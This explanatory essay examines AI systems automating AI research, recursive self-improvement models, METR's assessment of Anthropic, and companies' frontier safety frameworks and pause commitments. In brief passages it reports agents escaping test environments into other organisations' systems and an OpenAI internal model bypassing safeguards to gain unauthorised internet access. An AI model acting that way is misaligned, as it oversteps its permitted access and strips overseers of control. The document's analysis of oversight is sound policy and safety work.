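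In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To count as leading, Claude had to be able to complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the measurements, reports that Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and that AI did 0% with full autonomy. Claude therefore collaborated without leading in roughly two thirds of the work.

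Anthropic's own models assigned these grades. An AI judge can grade AI work too highly, so outsiders would need to check its grades, ideally with another company's model. A measure with fixed grades can also exaggerate change. Suppose Claude could do just under half of each of a hundred tasks in February and just over half by August. It would go from leading none of them to leading all of them, although it had improved only slightly. Leading a quarter of the work also does not mean causing a quarter of the progress, since one good decision about what to try can contribute more to progress than a hundred well-run experiments.

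In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set public targets of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had the intern, which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers at the same time and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

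More detailed figures followed in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. A company has to care whether such expensive work is any good, so the spending is some evidence that it is, though a company racing its rivals might also spend before it knows.

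Google DeepMind provided an early and unusually clear example in May 2025, when it described AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones to develop further. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which means an AI system had improved the process that makes its successors. Because that calculation was only a small part of training, total training time fell by just 1%.

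Critics have questioned the companies' motives. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that some sceptics see such warnings as business strategy, and that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe the company really wanted to slow down. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Claiming that AI will soon build itself can attract investors, but a company interested only in excitement would have had little reason to publish the 0% figure.

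Outside checks remain weak. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

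### Can AI do the research, or only the engineering?

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers decide in advance what counts as success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how slow the original program was, so a 52-fold speedup here doesn't imply the same speedup in real training. Still, on this task AI went from slightly below human performance to far above it in less than a year.

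Anthropic then tried a more open problem from safety research, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

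Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen the wrong next step. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model five months earlier.

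This comparison favours the model, because Anthropic chose moments when the person was wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the researcher were wrong in a tenth of all decisions, a model with those success rates would make the better choice in about 24% of cases, so it would be valuable as a second opinion but a bad replacement for the researcher.

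In an independent test with less favorable results, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and draw conclusions, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Salvaggio emphasizes that the agents continued with approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again.

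Two questions are a small sample, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question differently. But deciding what evidence would settle a question is a different skill from making a known program faster, and Anthropic's speed test does not measure it.

Anthropic anticipated this kind of objection. It argues that great ideas, such as the transformer, come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could do most of the work of improving AI while people supply a few ideas. But those people could then slow everything else down. Anthropic's staff already receive more code than they can review and more proposals than they can pursue. AI's share of the work therefore doesn't determine how much faster the whole process can go.

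### Does principle 22 apply to an AI company today?

Principle 22 requires strict controls on AI "designed to recursively self-improve" in a manner that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality". On a narrow reading, this does not cover Claude, which Anthropic sells as a general assistant and which lawyers and investigators use for work unrelated to AI research. On this reading, a system can be useful for AI research without being designed to improve itself. If usefulness were enough, the principle would also require strict controls on spreadsheets and programming languages, which AI researchers use every day. The people who approved the wording in 2017 were probably thinking of something closer to a seed AI, a program whose purpose is its own improvement.

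The argument for the broad reading is that rapid improvement across a series of models poses the same risk whether somebody planned it or it grew out of selling a popular coding tool. The words "could lead to" cover possible results, and Anthropic has already written that AI systems designing their own successors is "plausible" if current trends continue. A narrow reading would also be easy to exploit, since a company could avoid the principle by calling every model general-purpose.

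For the model alone, the principle's grammar supports the narrow reading. "Could lead to" describes the manner in which a system improves itself, so it doesn't extend the principle to a system that nobody designed for self-improvement. But the principle refers to "AI systems", and a system can include more than a model. Inside Anthropic, Claude works with software that assigns tasks to agents, runs their experiments, checks their code and feeds the results into the next model. Engineers built this arrangement to make better models. A developer's research set-up can therefore meet the first condition even if the product it sells does not.

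OpenAI's planned automated researcher is an easier case. The company plans to build an AI to do AI research and has set a date for completing it, which is probably about as close as a modern company will come to a system "designed to" recursively self-improve. The principle would cover it unless people controlled so much of the process that its improvements could not feed into further improvements, or the gains were bound to be slow.

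On this reading, the principle's strict controls would apply to the developer's own laboratory, not to an ordinary customer's copy of Claude. The laboratory's models are often more capable than those on sale, and they work on their successors months before the public sees them.

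## How fast could self-improving AI advance?

Principle 22 requires strict controls only where self-improvement could be rapid. Better AI speeds up self-improvement by doing more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) that the first person he talked to at Asilomar in 2017 asked him when the intelligence explosion would happen. He found the question absurdly forward then. He now takes it seriously, but still thinks self-improvement might stall and produce only somewhat better AI.

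### A model of the feedback loop

Economists measure progress in AI software by its efficiency, *A*. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

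Let *I* stand for all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. The simplest model connects effort and efficiency with one number, *r*:

A = I^r

Here *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the effort to double the efficiency.

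Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. With *k* as a constant, that gives

dI/dt = k × A

To double *A*, the researchers have to multiply *I* by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI is also working twice as fast as it was at the same point in the previous doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

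2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes the same time as the last if *r* is exactly 1, less time if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. This makes precise the premise missing from I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.78 times | 2 times | 2.69 times |
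| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 89% | 100% | 135% |
| Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 4.6 years | Infinite | Infinite |

The 4.6 years is the sum of a series that starts at six months and in which each term is 89% of the last. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.891), or about nine, times the first term, which is roughly four and a half years. Training an AI system always takes some calculation, so software can't become infinitely efficient, and the mathematical model must stop being accurate before the 4.6 years are up. It could still be a fair guide to the first few doublings.

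Progress would also continue with an *r* below 1, because a company can still hire people and buy chips. If *r* were 0.7, a company that tripled its total effort every year would make its software a little more than twice as efficient each year. But a low *r* does rule out progress that keeps speeding up through better software alone.

The model leaves out several things that would slow self-improvement. Twice as many AI researchers may do less than twice as much useful work, because they duplicate one another's ideas. Training a new AI model takes months, and testing an idea takes computing power. The easy improvements may also run out, which would lower *r*. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, engineers can at most double its speed.

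Assuming a fixed number of chips has the opposite effect, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If AI also raised economic output, it could sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not, though a slower one, because factories take time to build.

Efficiency is also different from ability. If a model cannot identify which research is worth pursuing, a million copies may not be able to either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats progress as having two effects: each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If people must do a tenth of the work, and extra work on other tasks cannot make up for it, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. For research to go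 a hundred times as fast, AI would have to take over nine tenths of the work people still do.

### Estimates of *r*

If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, *r* is easy to calculate. When annual research effort triples every year, total effort to date triples too. If efficiency also triples, it doubles once for each doubling of total effort, so *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues get this result because they estimate that algorithms, staff and experimental computing power all grew about threefold a year. Since 1 is the dividing line between a slowdown and an explosion, a small error in either growth rate could change the forecast from one to the other.

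Published growth rates differ widely. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while others include the later training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that overall efficiency improved about sixfold a year. The table shows the *r* that each rate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

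| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth in effort is also uncertain. By some estimates, staff numbers only double each year, and if total effort grew at that rate, every *r* in the table would be about 60% higher.

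Information from inside the companies suggests that some of the lower estimates of efficiency are too low. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power the company used for training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If outsiders overestimated the computing power used for recent models by more than they did for older ones, they credited chips with gains that came from software. Correcting this would raise the estimated growth of *A*, and *r* with it, unless research effort had also grown faster than anybody thought.

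The best-known case for an explosion without extra chips comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They imagine AI systems that can do every part of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new models. From the evidence they review, they argue there is a real possibility that the feedback from such systems would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. However, their data come from periods when people did the research, so *r* could be different once AI does it.

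A companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), gives a forecast based on values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 as the central value. The forecast also includes a ceiling on software efficiency and an immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. They say these figures are guesses. The two papers are not independent evidence, since Davidson and Houlden report that both rely heavily on a single set of estimates from 2024.

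### Would research run short of computing power?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If software improves a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, a company might have a vast number of automated researchers waiting to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how far extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power.

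They express this as the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better, but if it is below 1, they cannot. The table shows how much total research would increase if the number of chips stayed fixed and the two inputs started out equally important.

| Number of AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
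|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With a *σ* of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace. Whitfill and Wu find a software-only explosion implausible in that case, because ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved, and fast enough that human researchers alone could cause an explosion. With a *σ* of 1, an explosion is possible, but in the equal case above only if *r* is greater than 2.

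To estimate *σ*, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if chips can replace people. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

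They then counted experiments on near-frontier models instead of raw computing power. Frontier models had grown so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, as people do when they can't replace something. With this measure, *σ* came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

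The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not affect *σ*. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates of *σ* could be wrong, especially the one based on frontier experiments.

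Eth and Davidson answer the objection in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, noting that past software improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the waiting times could keep shrinking. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. But companies also use better software to train more capable models, and if useful experiments have to grow along with those models, the same chips can't run more of them. Doubling efficiency lets a company train the same model in half the time or a stronger one in the same time, but not get the full benefit of both.

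The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. An AI that made such predictions better than people do could avoid much of the bottleneck. One reason to doubt this is that the method Claude agents found for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In a more modest test, Conitzer asked an AI model to train the largest language model it could in an ordinary user's computing environment. The AI did all the work from one general instruction, but the new model was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most recent progress, still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

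### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research, but the increase will be smaller as long as people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score so that people can compare models that were not given the same tests.

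On their figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Each point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, so a doubling makes research about 1.5 times as fast. With an *r* of 1, the next doubling requires twice as much effort, so it takes 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, times as long. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

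The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong. It also describes the period since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself but might soon be.

Even then, the acceleration could be temporary or narrow. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. AI might also become much better at writing and speeding up software without becoming much better at medicine or management. Such progress would count as "rapidly increasing quality" under principle 22, but people outside the laboratories might notice little of it at first.

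### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of an actual acceleration comes from METR's work at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data included results for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

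METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the tests might have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

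Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be explained as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the pace before or after. The scores of the unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old rate. But METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

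Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it before publication. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable if the findings would help rivals move faster, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and an analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This contradicts the computing-power objection, at least in the short term, but readers can't check the reasons for that finding either.

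METR took no compensation from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divided computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated. Outsiders would still need similar access to another company to know whether Anthropic is typical.

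The scores mostly cover well-specified tasks, so Salvaggio's doubts about checkable work apply to them too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures, at about the time developers introduced models that write out their reasoning before answering. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change, which may be too little to detect one. The earlier speed-up shows that a new training method can accelerate progress without AI doing the research.

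### From a faster pace back to *r*

If AI has doubled the rate of overall progress, it must have accelerated researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment or see the secret evidence.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms already contributed two thirds of the progress, they would be improving 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other causes of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

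Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments have not accelerated, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times, because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times, which is surprisingly close, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Cotra's calculation also assumes a *σ* of 1, and a lower value would require an even larger increase in labour.

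Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from the eightfold increase in code per engineer at Anthropic. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on *r* and on whether the computing-power objection holds. One year of faster progress would not settle the question, because the beginning of an explosion can look the same as a single large boost for a year or more. Even if *r* were 0.7, progress would speed up when AI first took over a large part of the research, because total effort would jump. The doublings would start to take longer only later.

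Calculating *r* from the new pace also requires knowing how fast research effort has grown. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and now improves three times as fast, or 27-fold a year. If cumulative research effort also grew 27-fold, *r* is still 1. If effort grew ninefold, *r* is 1.5, and if it grew 81-fold, *r* is 0.75. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may have risen very steeply. But nobody outside the company knows how large that share was initially.

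Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic already has estimates of its algorithmic progress, and METR has seen them. With those estimates and a record of research spending, an economist could calculate *r* for at least one company.

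## What strict safety and control measures exist for self-improving AI?

Principle 22 does not define the strict controls it calls for, and AI companies have since written most of the rules themselves, in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next eight months.

### How a frontier safety framework works

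A company starts with a type of disaster, such as a biological attack, and works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that disaster much more likely. This ability becomes a capability threshold. The company then chooses tests that should give a warning before any model reaches the threshold, and repeats them as its models improve. For example, if specialists score 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the company might set its alarm at 45%. A model scoring 48% would then prompt closer study while there was still time to prepare.

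If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company must add the matching safeguards before continuing. These usually include stronger protection against theft of the model and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The strictest frameworks also require the company to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

Skill at AI research fits this scheme poorly. A model that is very good at training other models does no harm directly by training them, but it could shorten the time until later models can build weapons or escape control, perhaps to less time than the company needs to prepare. No single test can measure how fast a company is advancing, because that depends on its staff, chips and models combined.

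### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross the threshold for AI research in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A single model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also cross it if it made, or expected to make, as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two. For this second route, AI has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to look likely to bring further acceleration.

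The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of self-improvement capability. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if the company has, for several months, made generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds much like the assistant in the "High" definition.

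The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level if researchers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
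|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold for pace | Twice as fast, largely because of AI | Five times as fast, for several months | "Substantially" faster |
| How the company measures it | Trends across models, and forecasts | Tests of each model, and time between generations | Early-warning tests, and comparison with past progress |
| What follows | Security and monitoring plans, and public risk reports | No further development until adequate safeguards exist | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
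| Who decides | Company leaders, with outside review of risk reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The same progress could therefore count as an emergency at one company and as ordinary business at another. A company advancing about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic is, would be at Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. However, OpenAI attached the heavier consequence to its threshold. Google gave no number, so its staff will have to decide what "substantially" means when the time comes, possibly while a product is waiting to be released.

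OpenAI and Google also made their safety commitments partly conditional on what their competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google wrote that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These clauses are understandable, but they mean that one careless competitor could lead either company to weaken its own safeguards.

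In all three cases the company judges itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual body, chooses members of the company's board. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

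The strictest consequence was in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever their abilities got ahead of its safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. A 2025 version already treated two years of progress in one year as a threshold, and required much better security than the company then had.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also found that tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the highest levels of security might be impossible for any company to reach without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by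 stopping training while others raced ahead.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. *Time* reported that the company also kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

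Anthropic's point about testing is a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but it doesn't do much to justify dropping the consequence of crossing it. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to wait. The argument about competitors is more serious, but it would have been just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and had far less revenue to lose. Critics can fairly conclude that a company's promise to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it before it applies.

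### The threshold in the securities filing

Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared in a document for investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so whether an estimate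 of 1.97 meets the threshold is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic then changed its description of the problem twice in about two weeks, as it prepared to sell shares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November it wrote that it had met that definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

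The day before, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. It also makes sense to include expectations in the threshold, because benchmark scores reflect how productive research was months earlier, so a company that waits for them will act late.

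Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also removed such forecasts from METR's assessment.

Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, its policy is to keep thorough records of critical AI development work, watch for dangerous behaviour by both staff and AI systems, do ambitious security research, assess its models' goals systematically, and report on all this with outside review. The policy does not oblige it to stop anything. Some of the work is on schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished a better method of testing its safeguards against biological misuse in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also promises in the roadmap to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according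 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic will have passed its threshold for speed at least two months before it publishes this framework.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was at Asilomar in 2017, argued for developing AI more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by incidents that year in which agents from several companies got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

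Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger now, because today's models show the relevant faults. This is a reasonable argument about research on models, but legislatures and international negotiators could also have used three more years, whether or not the 2023 models were worth studying.

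He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and Mowshowitz read the October filing as confirming that the company would not slow down alone.

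The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic went somewhat further in November, postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

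Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would keep its researchers on the older model for an extra 12% of the time, which they might barely notice, while a 90-day wait would keep them on it for an extra 75%.

The wait would matter more if self-improvement became very fast. If each new model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, a company can complete at most 26 generations in a year. If every generation doubled the efficiency of AI software, that would allow a 67-million-fold gain. A 90-day wait would allow four doublings, or a 16-fold gain. Anthropic's version therefore allows much faster progress than anyone has achieved, although Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait. Anthropic also decides which of its models "advances the frontier" and has to wait.

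Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained internet access without permission. Unlike Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's followed a failure. Both delays show that a leading company can withstand a pause of some weeks, but they don't show that it could withstand a pause of a year.

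### The critics' charge and the company's reply

The Future of Life Institute, which published principle 22, now accuses Anthropic of ignoring the danger. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark wrote that the company's executives "wear two faces", warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, called on Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and to support a law requiring its competitors to stop too. The institute also cited the abandoned promise to pause.

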